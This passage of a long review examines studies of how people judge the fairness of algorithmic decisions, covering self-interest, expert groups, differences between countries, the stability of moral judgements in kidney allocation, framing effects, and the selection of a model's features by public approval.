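People may judge fairness differently when they have something to gain or lose from a decision. To test this, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave each participant their own result. In early 2019 they told 579 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk that the platform was trying out an algorithm to award its Master qualification, which gives workers access to better-paid tasks.

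The workers read how the algorithm had been developed and saw its error rates for different groups. In the unbiased version, the rates were about 6% for every group. In the biased version, they were 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and they also differed by age and race. The workers predicted whether they would pass, submitted their worker ID and learned their result. They then rated six statements about fairness on a seven-point scale. At the end, the researchers explained that they had assigned the results at random.

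Workers who failed rated the algorithm 1.04 points less fair than those who passed. Biased error rates lowered ratings by 0.41 points. Workers' own results therefore affected ratings more than twice as much as information about bias did. Four details of how the algorithm was built and used, including whether staff reviewed its decisions, together explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

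Workers who had expected to fail gave lower ratings if they failed than if they passed, although for them a pass suggested that the algorithm had made a mistake. This is hard to explain without self-interest, or at least disappointment. Most workers had expected to pass, however, and those who then failed may have given lower ratings because they could reasonably conclude that the algorithm made mistakes.

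The comparison with bias depends on the error rates that the researchers chose, and a larger gap between groups might have mattered more. The workers also did not know whether an error meant that a good worker failed or that a bad one passed. A group with many errors of the second kind would be better off.

Passing or failing affected women's fairness ratings more than men's. It also affected the ratings of people without a bachelor's degree more than those of people with more than a bachelor's degree, for whom it made little difference. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that education helps people think beyond their own interests. However, only 70 participants were in the most educated group, and the qualification may have been worth less to them.

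People seemed to respond to their own results but not to their group's interests. Women did not object significantly more than men to the biased version, even though it made four times as many errors about women. The bail survey also found no clear sign that people's age, gender or race affected whether they thought it fair to use that feature. One reason may be that people who failed the test had already experienced the result, while error rates only described what could happen to them.

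These results are a problem for any organisation that measures fairness by asking its users. Suppose that one algorithm passes 80% of applicants and another passes 40%, and that everyone rates the one that assessed them. On these estimates, the first algorithm would score about 0.4 points higher because more of its raters had passed. That difference is as large as the penalty for biased error rates, so a company could hide the effect of bias on its ratings by passing more people. Surveys that ask about decisions affecting strangers avoid this problem, but they leave out what people learn from being subject to a decision, which may have changed the views of those who had been to a bail hearing.

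### Programmers and lawyers

Experts might agree more than lay people do, because they know how an algorithm works or what the law requires. Kasinidou, Kleanthous and colleagues surveyed 99 students of computing and related subjects, most of them at British and other European universities (*I agree with the decision, but they didn't deserve this*, 2021). Kleanthous and Kasinidou put the same questions to 150 law students and young lawyers (*Legal Affiliates' Views on Algorithmic Decision-Making*, 2025).

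Both groups read about Sarah, the driver who did not get the cheapest insurance in the British study of explanations. They also read about an airline's system that moved Frank, a 55-year-old man, off an overbooked flight instead of Lisa, a 35-year-old woman. Both passengers were single and travelling alone.

| Answer | Computing students | Law students and young lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance: the factors were appropriate | 42% | 50% |
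| Insurance: the process was not fair | 48% | 46% |
| Insurance: Sarah did not deserve the outcome | 50% | 53% |
| Insurance: would not trust the system more than a human | 40% | 58% |
| Flight: the factors were not appropriate | 53% | 61% |
| Flight: the process was not fair | 57% | 69% |
| Flight: would not trust the system more than a human | 52% | 73% |

The computing students and the legal group differed most clearly in how much they trusted the system, and less in their judgements of fairness. Kleanthous and Kasinidou write that the computing students largely accepted the airline's decision while the legal group rejected it, but only 18% of the computing students agreed with the decision, so the contrast is weaker than they suggest. Neither group came close to consensus about Sarah's insurance.

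The third case was the $50,000 loan that US crowdworkers had judged in 2018. Like the crowdworkers, the computing students rated the proportional split as the most just, but the legal group preferred the equal split. Both groups rated giving everything to one applicant as the least just. Only the proportional version stated a repayment rate, and many computing students complained that the other versions did not, so their preference may partly reflect better information. The legal group also found the proportional version the best explained, but still preferred the equal split.

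The lawyers favoured equality and the programmers favoured merit, but the two groups also differed in ways other than profession. Of the legal participants, 66 were South African, and 45% were black. Black participants rated the equal split more favourably than white participants did, with a median of 5 out of 5 for the fairness of the process, compared with 3. This was the only decision on which they differed significantly. The preference for equality could therefore come from nationality or ethnicity as much as from legal training. Several years also separated the two surveys, during which public debate about AI changed.

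Participants' judgements did not always reflect their professional training in the way one would expect. Some computing students objected that using gender or race was illegal, but none of the legal participants mentioned this. When asked who should be held responsible for an unfair hiring system, 76% of the legal group chose the company that uses it and 57% chose the team that developed it. The computing students in Kleanthous, Kasinidou and colleagues (2022), *Perception of fairness in algorithmic decisions*, had mostly blamed the developers, even though many of them were preparing to become developers themselves.

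### Social workers and parents

A comparison within one study avoids some of these problems. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed four parents and eight social work students, five of whom had worked as social workers, about a child protection tool like the one in Allegheny County. In video calls of about 90 minutes, the participants explored invented cases based on the county's data and explained their views as they went.

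The researchers asked about three approaches to fairness: leaving a characteristic such as race out of the model, demographic parity, and equal error rates. They repeated each question for the child's age and gender, the family's race and use of public assistance, and the gender of the suspected abuser. Participants supported equal error rates in 67% of their answers, demographic parity in 43% and leaving the characteristic out in 42%. The social work students and the parents did not differ in their patterns of answers, although a study of 12 people could have detected only a very large difference.

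The participants also compared 14 pairs of cases and said whether the tool should give both equal priority or put one first. They all agreed on only one pair, in which one child faced a more serious allegation than the other. When the children differed only in age, six participants put the younger one first and five wanted equal priority. For this pair and two others, no more than six participants gave the same answer, so even the eight social work students must have disagreed among themselves.

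Some people shared a concern but disagreed about how to address it. One parent wanted race left out of the model because they thought including it would leave room for systemic racism, while one of the social work students wanted it included so that the model could correct for racial bias. Asking people whether they care about discrimination or support racial equality would not have revealed this disagreement.

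Other disagreements arose because participants interpreted the question differently. Some took "Should a fair algorithm have equal rates?" to be about whether equal rates would be enough to make an algorithm fair. Others took it to be about whether an algorithm needed equal rates to be fair, or whether someone should force it to have them. One parent liked the idea of similar rates but answered no because they thought a fair algorithm did not have to achieve them. Many who supported equal error rates also refused to make the tool less accurate for one group to get them. A developer who counted their answers as votes for an equal-error rule could build a tool that these participants would reject.

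These studies give little reason to expect that experts will agree on a rule. Most participants were students, so judges or developers with decades of experience may differ from them. But knowledge of child protection did not settle whether a younger child should come first. People can agree that younger children are more vulnerable and still disagree about whether age alone should decide. Experts can correct mistaken beliefs about what an algorithm does, but choosing among values is a different task.

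### Judgements in different countries

Most research on perceived fairness comes from Western democracies, so Starke and colleagues called for more work elsewhere. A link between people's politics and their views on using juvenile records may depend on how Americans argue about crime, so it may not hold in a country with different parties and courts. Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people's ideas of fairness are more self-serving in individualistic societies such as the United States. The large effect of failing the Mechanical Turk test might therefore be smaller in less individualistic societies.

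More recent studies cover more countries. Szafran and Bach (2024), in *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, analysed 3,697 written answers from the German Internet Panel, which recruits its members by random sampling. Respondents rated automated decisions in several settings and explained why they considered them fair or unfair. Szafran and Bach sorted the reasons into 23 categories under four themes: the human element in decisions, flaws in the data, the effects of AI on society, and the properties of AI itself. Many of these reasons resemble those given in the British interviews, in which people also complained about missing information and the lack of human contact. This suggests that people in the two countries share some objections, though it doesn't show that they give them the same weight.

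In *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025) designed a bilingual survey for university students in Bangladesh. They asked about ride-sharing, beauty filters, targeted advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants, which the students knew from everyday life. Such a survey can show what Bangladeshi students think about these services, but it can't establish that they differ from Americans, because the Americans were mostly asked about bail, loans and jobs.

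Comparing separate national studies can mislead. In a survey of 958 Dutch adults reported by Szafran and Bach, people generally expected AI to make fairer decisions than humans, whereas the meta-analysis of decisions about employees and job applicants found the opposite. The results may differ because of the countries studied or because of the questions asked. The Dutch survey asked about AI in general rather than a particular decision, and people may imagine a neutral calculator when they hear "AI" and an unfair rejection when they read about a job applicant.

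A proper comparison would ask similar people in several countries the same questions, which is harder than translating a questionnaire. The 2022 bail survey recruited only people in the United States so that respondents would have a basic understanding of its legal system. Respondents elsewhere might reject a feature because they misunderstand what bail is for, and this would look like a cultural difference in values. Replacing bail with a local example would solve that problem but make the answers harder to compare. The loan question partly avoids this problem because borrowing money is familiar in most countries. Asking it of law students and computing students in both South Africa and Britain would help show whether the preference for an equal split comes from the profession or the country.

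## Whether a person gives the same judgement twice

Building a person's fairness judgement into an algorithm is only reasonable if the person would give much the same answer on another day, because the algorithm will keep applying that answer without asking again. Nearly all the studies described so far asked each person each question once, so they can measure consensus between people but not response stability, which is how often one person gives the same answer to the same question on different occasions.

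Suppose a woman says on Monday that it is fair for a court to use a defendant's juvenile record, and says on Friday that it is unfair. She may have had no firm view and picked an answer more or less at random both times. She may have read a sentence about juvenile records on Monday and seen a graph on Friday. Or she may have thought about it during the week and decided that adults should not be punished for what they did at 15. A developer should average out random variation, vary the presentation so that no single format decides the result, and adopt the new answer if she changed her mind for a reason. However, the developer cannot tell from the two answers alone which explanation is correct.

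### Choosing between the same patients again

No published study appears to have asked people the same question about an algorithm's fairness on several days with no intervention in between. The best evidence comes from a different moral choice, which of two patients should get the only available kidney. This evidence is indirect but relevant, because algorithms already help to match kidneys with patients, and some researchers want those algorithms to follow the public's moral preferences.

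Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited people online for up to ten sessions in two weeks. Each session had 60 scenarios, nearly all of them pairs of imaginary patients. In Study Two, the patients could differ in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependants, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight. Most pairs were random, but six appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice per session in Study Two. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients between left and right to make repeated pairs harder to recognise. They analysed only the people who gave at least 300 answers, who were 19 of 30 in Study One and 52 of 82 in Study Two.

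The researchers designed three of the repeated pairs to be easy and three to be contested. In one contested pair, Patient A would gain 10 years, has one elderly dependant, has waited five years, could work 20 hours a week and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependants, has waited three years, could work 40 hours and is obese. The researchers measured a person's stability on a pair as the share of their answers that went to the patient they chose more often. Someone who chose Patient A in eight of ten answers is 80% stable.

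| Pair in Study Two | Share of all answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Contested 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Contested 2 (the example above) | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Contested 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

In Study One, stability on the easy pairs was also about 99%. Only one of the pairs the researchers expected to be contested really divided people, and stability on that pair was 90%.

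These percentages make people seem more consistent than they are. The score cannot fall below 50%, and someone who tossed a coin every time would average about 59% over 20 answers, because one patient would usually come out ahead by luck. If a person is 86% stable, the chance that one of two answers is their usual choice and the other is not is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%, so two answers match only about 76% of the time.

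People also varied widely around these averages. On the first contested pair, 20 people never changed their answer, while nine were less than 70% stable. Only five of the 52 were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

Suppose a developer asks someone 20 contested questions, once each, and builds the answers into an algorithm. If the person gives their usual answer to each question 86% of the time, and the answers are independent, the chance that all 20 match their usual answers is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. On average, about three of the 20 will differ. If the person gives their usual answer 99% of the time, the chance that all 20 match is 82%. In practice, more than 5% of people would match on all 20, because some people never waver and others waver a lot, but the developer could not identify them without asking the questions again.

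### Close calls

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the instability. Participants in Study Two had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Leaving out quick answers did not significantly change average stability. For contested pairs, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer. In the example above, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice. The number of differences between the patients does not explain much either. The patients in one easy pair differed in all five features, as they did in the contested pairs, but people were 99% stable on it.

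Boerstler and colleagues found better evidence that people waver when the two patients seem about equally deserving. They used the Bradley–Terry model, a kind of logistic regression that adds up each patient's weighted features into a score and turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

log [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = score of A − score of B

Suppose one person's weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.8 for each dependant. A patient who would gain 10 years and has one dependant scores 1.8, and a patient who would gain 20 years and has none scores 2.0. The difference is 0.2, so the model predicts that this person will choose the second patient 55% of the time. If instead the first patient has no dependants and the second has two, the scores are 1.0 and 3.6, and the prediction rises to 93%.

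For the contested pairs, the correlation between stability and the difference in scores was 0.43. This correlation may be partly circular, because the researchers seem to have estimated each person's weights from all of that person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs. If a person wavers on a pair, the estimated weights will tend to put its two scores close together. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, avoided this problem by estimating the weights only from pairs that were not repeated. It still found that people were less stable when the scores were closer.

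This makes it harder to learn a person's standards, because close calls are also the most informative. Choosing a patient who has both more years to gain and more dependants doesn't show how a person weighs years against dependants. That requires a choice between a patient with more years to gain and one with more dependants, and people waver on such choices.

### Does the person's whole approach change?

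The repeated pairs cover only six cases. To study the other answers, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each of a person's sessions. They used each model to predict a choice for every possible pair of patients (5.76 million pairs in Study Two) and counted how often two models predicted the same choice. The table shows the average agreement for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees.

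| Models compared | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Different sessions of the same person | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Different sessions of a perfectly consistent rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The last row shows how much disagreement between sessions could appear even if a person's judgements never changed. To estimate this, the researchers invented a decision-maker who always follows the same rule. In Study Two, the rule gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer, breaks a tie by the number of elderly dependants, then by the years gained, and so on. The researchers applied the rule to the pairs that participants had seen and trained models on the results. The models still disagreed about 11% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to learn even a fixed rule exactly. So about 11 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement between a real person's sessions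 could arise without any change in their judgements, and only about nine suggest real inconsistency.

Even nine may be too many. The invented rule is easy to learn because waiting time alone decides about three quarters of all pairs. A person who weighs five features against each other could be just as consistent but harder to model.

Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with others (80% against 73%). They measured people's agreement with themselves using models trained on single sessions, but measured agreement between people using models trained on all of each person's sessions, which contained up to ten times as many answers. The single-session models contain more error, which partly explains the small gap and makes people look less consistent than they are.

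Keswani and colleagues' larger study helps to separate random variation from real change. They analysed 404 people who had each completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The models of a person's sessions agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Random variation alone would not produce this pattern, which suggests that some people's way of deciding really changed.

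Some participants came to rely on fewer features. They may have decided that, say, obesity should not count, or they may have got tired of comparing eight features 60 times per session. We can't tell which from their choices alone, yet a developer should respect a change of mind and ignore the effects of fatigue. The figures may also overstate how consistent the general public is. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but did not complete three sessions, and those who did were probably more conscientious.

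### Indifference and indecision

A person's answer can change while their view stays the same. Someone who thinks that two patients have equal claims, for example, may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A survey that makes people choose between the two cannot record that view, but one with a third option can. Boerstler and colleagues accept that answers can change for this reason, but note that the patients will care which of them is picked.

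In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked 122 people 15 questions about who should get a kidney, and let about half of them answer "flip a coin".

| | Could choose a coin flip (62 people) | Had to choose a patient (60 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the more popular patients | 581 | 751 |
| Votes for the less popular patients | 74 | 149 |
| Votes for a coin flip | 275 | – |
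| Popular patients' share, with coin flips split equally | 77% | 83% |

Many people who would rather not choose between two patients still lean towards one. If people chose the coin only when they were indifferent, they would split evenly when they had to choose a patient, and the last row would show the same share for both groups. The figures are instead what we would expect if about 71% of the coin flips had become votes for the more popular patient. The statistical test treated each person's 15 answers as independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the result (p < 0.01) suggests.

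McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drinks less, but when they were allowed to flip a coin instead, most did. People who have to choose might well give the same answer every time. An algorithm trained on those answers would let one drink a week decide who gets a kidney, which most of these people would probably not endorse. A stable answer therefore doesn't necessarily express a standard that the person wants anyone to apply.

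A second experiment looked at why people choose the coin. Each of 132 people judged 40 pairs, and 106 of them chose the coin at least once. The researchers compared several mathematical models of this behaviour. In the simplest, a person flips a coin when the patients are too similar. If d is the difference between the patients' scores and λ measures the person's readiness to leave the choice to chance, then:

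P(coin flip) = e^λ / (e^d + e^(−d) + e^λ)

With λ at 0.5, the probability is 45% when d is 0.2 and 18% when d is 2. This model was the best fit for 29 of the 106 people. For 22, the best fit was a model in which people flip a coin when both patients seem deserving, for eight it was one in which they do so when neither seems deserving enough, and for 11 it was one in which they do so when the patients are very different. For most of the rest it was a neural network, which does not show why they were undecided. The researchers had only 20 answers from which to fit each person's model, so they may have misclassified many individuals. Still, the results give little support to the common assumption that people are undecided only when the options seem equal. Some may flip a coin because they do not want to be responsible for the decision.

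*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that language models expressed indecision in very few cases, far fewer than people did. A developer who surveyed a language model instead of people would miss the cases in which people would rather not choose.

### What a large sample can cancel

Random variation matters less if the developer only needs to know what most people think. If 60% of people usually favour Patient A, 40% usually favour Patient B, and everyone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, A will get about 57% of the votes in a large survey (0.60 × 0.86 + 0.40 × 0.14), which is still a majority. But A can lose if its supporters waver more than B's. If A's supporters give their usual answer only 75% of the time and B's always do, A gets 45%. Averaging across people also doesn't help if a tool is supposed to follow one particular doctor's judgement.

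The way information is presented can push everyone's judgements in the same direction, so its effects do not cancel out. In their experiment, van Berkel and colleagues analysed 75 people's judgements about whether algorithms that predict reoffending or loan default should use certain features. Some people saw the data for each feature as a short text summary and others saw it as a scatterplot.

For loans, showing people text instead of a scatterplot roughly halved the odds that they would include a demographic feature such as age, but doubled the odds for a feature specific to the decision, such as the size of the loan. If half of the people who see a scatterplot would include a feature, these estimates imply that about 31% of those who see text would include it if it is demographic, and 68% if it is specific to the decision. A developer who kept every feature with majority support could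 therefore build different algorithms depending on the format. Some participants complained that they could not read the graphs, so misunderstanding may explain part of the effect.

The format also affects choices between whole models. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023), participants chose the fair model 49.8% of the time when they read about the models in text and 34.8% when they saw bar charts. Neither format is neutral, so neither percentage is obviously people's real preference.

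The scatterplot experiment compared different people, so it cannot show how many individuals would change their answer if they saw both formats. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers cannot accurately estimate how much framing affects moral judgements from such comparisons alone, and also need to show each person more than one version. But seeing several versions can change people's answers. In Binns and colleagues' British study of explanations, the style of explanation mattered much more to people who saw all the styles than to people who saw only one.

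### Changing one's mind for a reason

Inconsistent judgements are a problem for moral argument as well as for software. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, point out that if someone makes incompatible judgements about the same act in the same circumstances, they cannot both be correct. A philosopher who tests theories against such judgements cannot know which one to use, unless the person had a good reason to change their mind.

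In one study, 288 people, nearly all from the UK, rated six dilemmas in which someone can sacrifice one person to save five, then rated them again about a week later. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66, which is typical of questionnaires about morality. Depending on the dilemma, between 8% and 20% of participants moved from one side of the scale to the other. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found similar stability for these dilemmas and two moral questionnaires, and concluded that reasoned changes of mind could not easily explain why answers changed.

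People rely more on reasons when they have to explain their judgements. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States about kidney allocation. The interviewers first asked which features should count, then presented three pairs of patients, two of them from the study by Boerstler and colleagues.

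Four people changed their opinion about a feature during their interviews. Two did so when the interviewer asked why dependants did or did not matter. Another had said that working hours should not count, but then decided that they indicate quality of life after the transplant. A survey would probably have recorded the opinions these people held before they thought about the question. The researchers did not interview them again, so nobody knows whether the new opinions lasted.

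The interviews also suggest why some answers look random when they are not. Six people were unsure of their judgements, and some wanted more information about the patients. A person who has to guess at missing facts may guess differently next time. Others followed rules that a model with a fixed weight for each feature would miss, so it would count some of their consistent decisions as mistakes. One person cared whether a patient had any dependants but not whether there were one or two, and another gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar.

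Pierson (2017), in *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness*, studied whether students changed their minds about algorithms after a class on algorithmic fairness. Students in two computer science courses read ProPublica's article about COMPAS before class, then completed the same survey before and after an hour-long lecture and discussion. The table gives the average answers of 65 men and 22 women on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean more agreement.

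| Question | Men, before and after | Women, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Use gender to recommend courses, even if women get fewer recommendations for science? | 2.1, 2.5 | 1.4, 1.6 |
| Reduce racial disparities in crime prediction at the expense of accuracy? | 4.4, 4.4 | 5.3, 5.0 |
| Use algorithms rather than judges to predict reoffending? | 3.6, 4.6 | 2.8, 3.9 |
| Let companies keep criminal justice algorithms secret? | 2.2, 1.6 | 1.9, 1.3 |
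| Is COMPAS unfair? | 5.3, 5.2 | 5.5, 4.9 |

After the class, students were significantly more willing to use algorithms instead of judges and to let the course program use gender, and less willing to allow secrecy. The averages of both men and women moved by a whole point in the same direction, which random variation would not have caused, so the class must have had an effect. But the students may not all have reconsidered the arguments. Pierson had presented transparency as a principle on which academics largely agree, and some students may have repeated what they had just heard. No later survey tested whether the changes lasted.

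The class did not bring the students' opinions closer together overall. Their answers about using gender in course recommendations became more spread out, and women remained more opposed to using it than men. Women were also more opposed among 163 people whom Pierson recruited through social media and email lists (2.9 for men and 1.7 for women) and among 573 people in a Google survey (3.0 for men and 2.5 for women). Opinions about COMPAS hardly changed, although much of the lecture was about problems with ProPublica's analysis. Pierson suggested that people's views on what fairness means may be harder to change than their views on whether algorithms predict better than judges.

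*Crowdsourcing Perceptions of Fair Predictors for Machine Learning* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to measuring the same person's fairness judgements twice. Sixty US crowdworkers in groups of three voted privately on whether a model that predicts reoffending should use each of 11 features. They then discussed the feature in a chatroom, and voted again if the first vote had not been unanimous. Some participants gave good reasons to reconsider. One pointed out that drink-driving can be a felony in one state and a lesser offence in another, which persuaded the others to stop relying on the degree of the charge.

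Of the 222 second votes, 48 (21.6%) differed from the same person's first vote. The share was 30.2% in groups with an appointed leader and 15.1% in groups without one, so the way the researchers organised the discussion mattered. But it is hard to say how many people the discussion persuaded. Someone who gives their usual answer to a contested kidney choice 86% of the time would give different answers on two occasions about 24% of the time, with no discussion at all. The crowdworkers voted again within minutes and presumably remembered their first vote, so fewer would have changed it by chance. Another 30 people, working alone, judged the features but voted only once. A second vote from them would have shown how many people change their answer without hearing anyone else's.

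## Selecting an algorithm's inputs by public approval

Votes on single features, like those that van Berkel and colleagues collected, aren't enough to choose a model, because a model uses several features at once and different people may object to different ones. *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's procedural fairness as the share of people who approve of every feature the model uses. A developer can then search for the most accurate model that reaches a chosen share. The same team first tried the idea in a workshop paper, *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016), which gives more of the numbers.

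### The approval share

If F is the set of features in a model, the formula is:

fairness of F = (number of people who approve of every feature in F) / (number of people asked)

Unfairness is 1 minus this number, that is, the share of people who object to at least one feature. Suppose ten people judge three features. People 1 to 9 approve of feature A, people 1 to 7 approve of B, and people 4 to 10 approve of C.

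| Features in the model | Who approves of all of them | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 9 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 to 7 | 0.7 |
| C | 4 to 10 | 0.7 |
| A and B | 1 to 7 | 0.7 |
| A and C | 4 to 9 | 0.6 |
| B and C | 4 to 7 | 0.4 |
| A, B and C | 4 to 7 | 0.4 |

B and C are equally popular, but adding B to A reduces approval less than adding C does, because the only person who objects to A, person 10, also objects to B. The developer therefore needs to know who approved of each feature, not just what percentage did.

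Adding a feature can never reduce unfairness, because anyone who objects to a feature already in the model still objects. A feature also adds no more unfairness to a set of features than it would to a smaller set within it, a property known as submodularity. On its own, B has three objectors (8, 9 and 10), but adding it to A brings only two new ones, because person 10 already objects to A. Each new feature can still add more unfairness than the one before. If the developer adds A, then B, then C, unfairness rises by 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.3.

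Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues thought that people can judge whether a feature is relevant or private, but are bad at predicting how it will affect a model's results. They therefore asked about three kinds of approval and used the data to decide which kind applies:

- Outright approval means that a person considers the feature fair to use, without knowing its effects.
- Approval given accuracy means that the person considers it fair if it makes predictions more accurate. If the feature does so, the formula counts these people. Otherwise, it counts those who approve outright.
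- Approval despite disparity means that the person considers it fair even if it makes one group more likely than another to receive a mistaken high-risk prediction. The formula counts these people if the feature increases the difference in error rates between groups, and those who approve outright if it does not.

### What people approved

The 2018 paper covers predictions of whether defendants in the Broward County data will reoffend, based on nine features, and whether a person stopped by the New York police is carrying an illegal weapon, based on 30 features. Those 30 features come from records of stops in 2011 and include the precinct, the suspect's build and whether the suspect acted furtively. For each dataset, 200 US crowdworkers answered yes or no to the three questions about each feature. The workshop paper reports exact percentages from an earlier survey of 100 crowdworkers about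 the Broward County features.

| Feature | Fair outright | Fair if it raises accuracy | Fair even if it raises racial disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Description of current charge | 86% | 92% | 71% |
| Degree of current charge | 85% | 91% | 69% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 65% | 71% | 53% |
| Other juvenile offences | 63% | 69% | 52% |
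| Defendant's age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Defendant's gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Defendant's race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

Most people rejected using age and gender when the question set no conditions, but most accepted both if they made predictions more accurate. A developer who kept every feature with majority support would therefore build a different model depending on which survey question they used. Each person answered all three questions, so some may have changed their answer because they thought the new wording called for it. In the 2018 survey, very liberal respondents withdrew their approval much more often than very conservative ones when a feature increased disparity.

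### Finding the most accurate acceptable model

The developer's problem is to choose the set of features F that gives:

the highest accuracy(F), subject to unfairness(F) ≤ t

Here t is the largest share of objectors the developer will accept, so the approval share must be at least 1 − t. Suppose that in the ten-person example, a model with A and B is right 64% of the time, one with A and C 66%, and one with all three 68%, and that every other model is less accurate. If at least 40% of people must approve, the developer uses all three features. If 60% must approve, the best choice is A and C, and at 70% it is A and B. Raising the requirement from 60% to 70% replaces C with B, so the developer cannot find the best set just by starting with every feature and removing the least popular ones in turn.

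Grgić-Hlača and colleagues trained all 512 (2⁹) models possible with nine features. With 30 features there are more than a billion, so they used an existing algorithm that exploits submodularity. It approximates unfairness by giving each feature a fixed penalty, solves this easier problem, and repeats the process with a new approximation. The algorithm's mathematical guarantee doesn't strictly apply, because a model's accuracy is only approximately submodular. They therefore compared its results with the true best models for the nine Broward County features and for the 16 most informative police features, and found them close to optimal.

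They also tried the reverse problem, looking for the fairest model that met a minimum accuracy. The algorithm sometimes returned a model just short of that minimum. With all 30 police features, the model fell short in six of 21 runs, by at most 0.6 percentage points.

Choosing inputs by public approval reduced accuracy somewhat in both datasets. In the workshop paper, a Broward County model with no features, which makes the same prediction about everyone, was right 55.6% of the time. The most accurate model reached 68.1%. It used age, gender, race, prior offences and two kinds of juvenile offence, and only 12% of people approved of all of these outright. A model that used only the number of prior offences had 95% approval and reached 63.0%. Its gain over the model with no features was about 60% of the most accurate model's gain. The best model without age, gender or race reached 64.5%.

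The 2018 paper shows that the main conflict is between accuracy and public approval. When the researchers allowed up to 55% of people to object, the algorithm dropped the details of the charge and the juvenile felonies, used only prior offences and age, and became much more accurate. But a model that only 45% of people have to accept can hardly be called publicly approved, and a developer who requires a majority would lose the gain in accuracy.

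The size of these losses in accuracy is uncertain because the studies used ProPublica's data without Barenstein's correction, which puts the overall rate of reoffending at 36.2%. At that rate, predicting that nobody will reoffend is right about 64% of the time. Models trained on the corrected data would have different accuracies, and the gaps between them might change.

### Approved features can stand in for rejected ones

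Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also measured how unequal each model's errors were, by adding the difference in false positive rates between white and non-white people to the difference in false negative rates. In both datasets, models with high approval had similar error rates for the two groups. The researchers found that this happened because the approved features in these datasets were only weakly correlated with race, and they did not expect high approval to ensure similar error rates in general.

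Suppose that 80% of police stops of black people, and 20% of police stops of white people, happen in one precinct. A model that labels everyone stopped there high-risk will give that label to 80% of the black people stopped and 20% of the white people, without using race. If 70% of respondents approve of using the precinct, the model's approval share is 0.7, and it would still be 0.7 if the precinct were unrelated to race. Bian and You make the same criticism of leaving protected characteristics out of models in general, since the remaining information may reveal them.

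Some people who accept the use of the precinct will reject it if it increases racial disparity, so it helps to ask whether they approve of a feature despite disparity. But the researchers tested each feature's effect by adding it to a model with no other features, and ignored changes below a threshold. Height, weight and build, which are all in the police data, might each reveal too little about a person's sex to exceed the threshold but reveal a lot together. Testing features in combination would catch this, but each feature's measured effect would then depend on the others, and the proof of submodularity would no longer apply.

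### Approving of features is different from approving of a model

The formula treats anyone who approves of each feature separately as approving of a model that uses them all. But someone might accept the use of either the charge or the number of juvenile felonies on its own and still think it excessive to count both against a defendant.

Adding a feature can also make a model more acceptable. In the child protection study by Cheng and colleagues, one social work student wanted the model to include race so that it could correct for racial bias. This student might reject a model that uses only past reports of abuse but accept one that also uses race. Yet adding race cannot raise the model's approval share. The measure also gives a perfect score to a model with no features, such as one that recommends jail for every defendant.

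The approval share also doesn't depend on how a model uses its features. Most people who approve of using prior offences presumably expect a longer record to mean a higher risk. A faulty model that treated a longer record as a sign of lower risk would still score 0.95.

Unstable answers can also lower measured approval, because one mistaken "no" is enough to remove a person's support. Suppose that 60% of people approve of all four features in a model, that everyone else objects to exactly one, and that everyone gives their usual answer to each question 95% of the time. A supporter will then answer "yes" to all four questions in only 81% of surveys (0.95⁴). Few objectors will appear to be supporters, so measured approval will average about 51%, not 60%. This error grows with the number of features, so the method favours small models partly because of random variation. Asking each question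 several times would reduce the problem.

The method also needs a list of features short enough for each person to judge every one. That is possible for nine facts about a defendant, but not for a system that reads a probation officer's report or analyses a video interview. People could say whether it is fair to use the report as a whole, but a report may mention both a defendant's convictions and their brother's. A system might use either, and a single answer would not distinguish between them.

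### Measuring what a model relies on

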